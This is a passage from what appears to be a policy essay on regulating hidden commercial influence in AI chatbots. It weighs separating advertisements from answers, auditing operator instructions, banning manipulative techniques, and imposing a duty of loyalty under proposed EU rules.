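A label can mark a product's name, but some forms of commercial influence contain nothing to label. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of influence: mentioning a product, framing a subject favourably, redirecting what a user does, and shaping preferences over time. A diet plan that presents calorie counting as essential, without naming an app, would suit every maker of calorie apps even though no sentence in it is an advertisement. This is one reason to consider remedies that do not depend on the reader.

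The simplest rule would separate the recommendation from the operator's commercial aims. An advertising system could use the question and the finished answer to choose an advertisement to show beside them, but the model writing the answer would receive no information about sponsors. OpenAI has promised something similar, and a company that breaks such a public promise can already face action for deception. A law would extend the duty to operators that have made no such promise.

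Separation works only if it covers every stage of the process. In Li's headphone experiment, the harm came from a biased question asked before the final choice. An operator could also favour its own products through training, which is harder to switch off than an instruction. Separation also doesn't address marketing on web pages that the model reads.

A fair objection is that free services could suffer. If advertisements inside the answer sell much more than advertisements beside it, an operator that gives them up loses revenue, and may respond with tighter limits on free use or more boxes on the screen. But users also pay for hidden advertisements. If a chatbot steers someone to an app that costs $20 a year more than an equally good rival, and the operator earns $5 for doing so, the user would have been better off paying the operator $5 directly. These figures are invented, and the comparison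 would change if the sponsored app cost no more than the others.

Qiu and Mei accept that people with limited time may benefit when a system shows them relevant products. Separating advertisements from the answer preserves most of this benefit, since a relevant advertisement can still appear below the plan. The strongest case for paid mentions within the answer concerns new products. A chatbot may not know about a good app released last month, but the app's maker has good reason to publicise it. An operator could meet this need by letting any company submit accurate product information free of charge.

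### Auditing the instructions

An operator that hides an instruction from users still has it in writing, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could read it. An auditor could also run the chatbot with and without the instruction and compare how often it recommends the sponsor. These checks would meet the first two of Qiu and Mei's three practical tests for trustworthy commercial influence, which are that someone can identify it, measure it and contest it.

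The measurement takes much more data than any user could collect. Suppose a chatbot names PlateTally in 30% of diet plans without the sponsorship instruction and 35% with it. An auditor would need about 1,400 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the instruction raised the rate to 90%, about ten from each would be enough. Software can ask several thousand questions in an afternoon, so an auditor could detect even the smaller effect.

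Reading an operator's instructions would not be enough for an audit, because models can respond very differently to the same ones, as they did in the flight-booking experiments. Operators also change their instructions and models often, so an audit may be out of date within a month.

Companies would object that their instructions are trade secrets and sometimes contain security measures. Giving an auditor confidential access would address much of this objection, but the public would have to trust the auditor. A small business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model would find repeated audits expensive, which is a reason to audit the largest services first. ZwillGen's point about baselines is strong when the bias comes from the model's training, because there may be no instruction to remove and therefore no obvious version to compare with.

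### Limiting techniques

A ban on particular techniques protects people who never see a label. The Digital Fairness Act would blacklist ten deceptive design practices, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. It would also prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The comparable rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, so the new one would reach many more businesses. It is less clear whether a chatbot's sentences are part of its interface.

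For chatbots, a sensible list of banned practices might include denying that an advertiser has paid, inventing praise from critics and using a person's distress to choose a sales pitch. Utah already bans the last of these for mental-health chatbots, and also bans using anything the person typed to choose advertisements. A supplier that can't use the conversation has to show everyone much the same advertisements, so someone who would have welcomed a suggestion for a sleep diary won't get one. That loss of relevance seems acceptable in a conversation that resembles therapy, but not when somebody asks for running shoes.

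Regulators would find it hard to ban other techniques, such as the caveats that chatbots added about rival books in the bookshop study. They could forbid false caveats but would struggle to forbid selective ones, because any short answer has to leave something out. ZwillGen makes a similar objection to the FTC's proposal, arguing that there is no external standard for the "best" output.

Politicians may also prefer a control that users operate themselves. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the EU proposal largely responds to addictive design, such as endless scrolling, by letting users turn it off. The Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the likely result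 to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people came to blame the privacy law. A switch for "commercial suggestions", buried in a chatbot's settings, could similarly frustrate users and lead them to blame the law.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients loyalty, which means putting the client's interests before their own. Applied to an AI adviser, this would forbid the operator from recommending a worse product because it pays more, even if the operator disclosed the payment. The Digital Fairness Act's rule on paid contracts requires less than that, although Legal 500 describes it as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. An agent could propose an inferior app and still comply, as long as it disclosed its commission and waited for the user to press "confirm". In Greubel and colleagues' study, investors followed the bank's chatbot even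 though they knew about the bank's bonus.

The rule may have more effect by changing business models. An agent funded by subscriptions could complete purchases on its own, whereas one funded by commissions would have to ask the user each time it proposed a paid contract. If people prefer agents that don't interrupt them, companies will have a reason to give up commissions. But people who can't afford a subscription would still use agents with conflicts of interest, and they may stop reading the confirmation requests after seeing many of them.

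The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes a broader duty on businesses. It would extend "professional diligence", the standard of care that EU law expects of traders, so that exploiting a consumer's weaker position online would breach it. This would put the burden on the company, as a duty of loyalty does, without requiring it to act as the user's representative. The proposed duty is vague, and companies would learn what it means mainly through litigation.

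Loyalty is easiest to enforce where one choice is clearly better, as with two funds that track the same index and differ only in their fees. It is harder to enforce with calorie apps, because an operator could nearly always find a reason why the sponsored one suits the user. Bad advice can also be sincere. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that human financial advisers sometimes buy for themselves the same costly products they recommend to clients. They also cite evidence that few people take up offers of unbiased advice, so a loyal adviser might still have few customers.

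Even a loyal agent cannot always get its user the best deal. On the day the Commission published its proposal, United Airlines changed its contract to forbid AI agents from buying its tickets. Rijo reports that agents may still search for fares and display them. An agent that buys only from merchants that allow it will have a practical reason to favour those merchants, even if none of them pays it.

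A shop's own assistant is different because people don't expect a running-shoe company's chatbot to send customers to a competitor, and a duty to do so would put an end to most such assistants. Legislators would have to decide which systems are advisers and which are sellers. A general-purpose chatbot can be both in the same conversation if it writes diet plans, hosts brands' own agents and takes payment.
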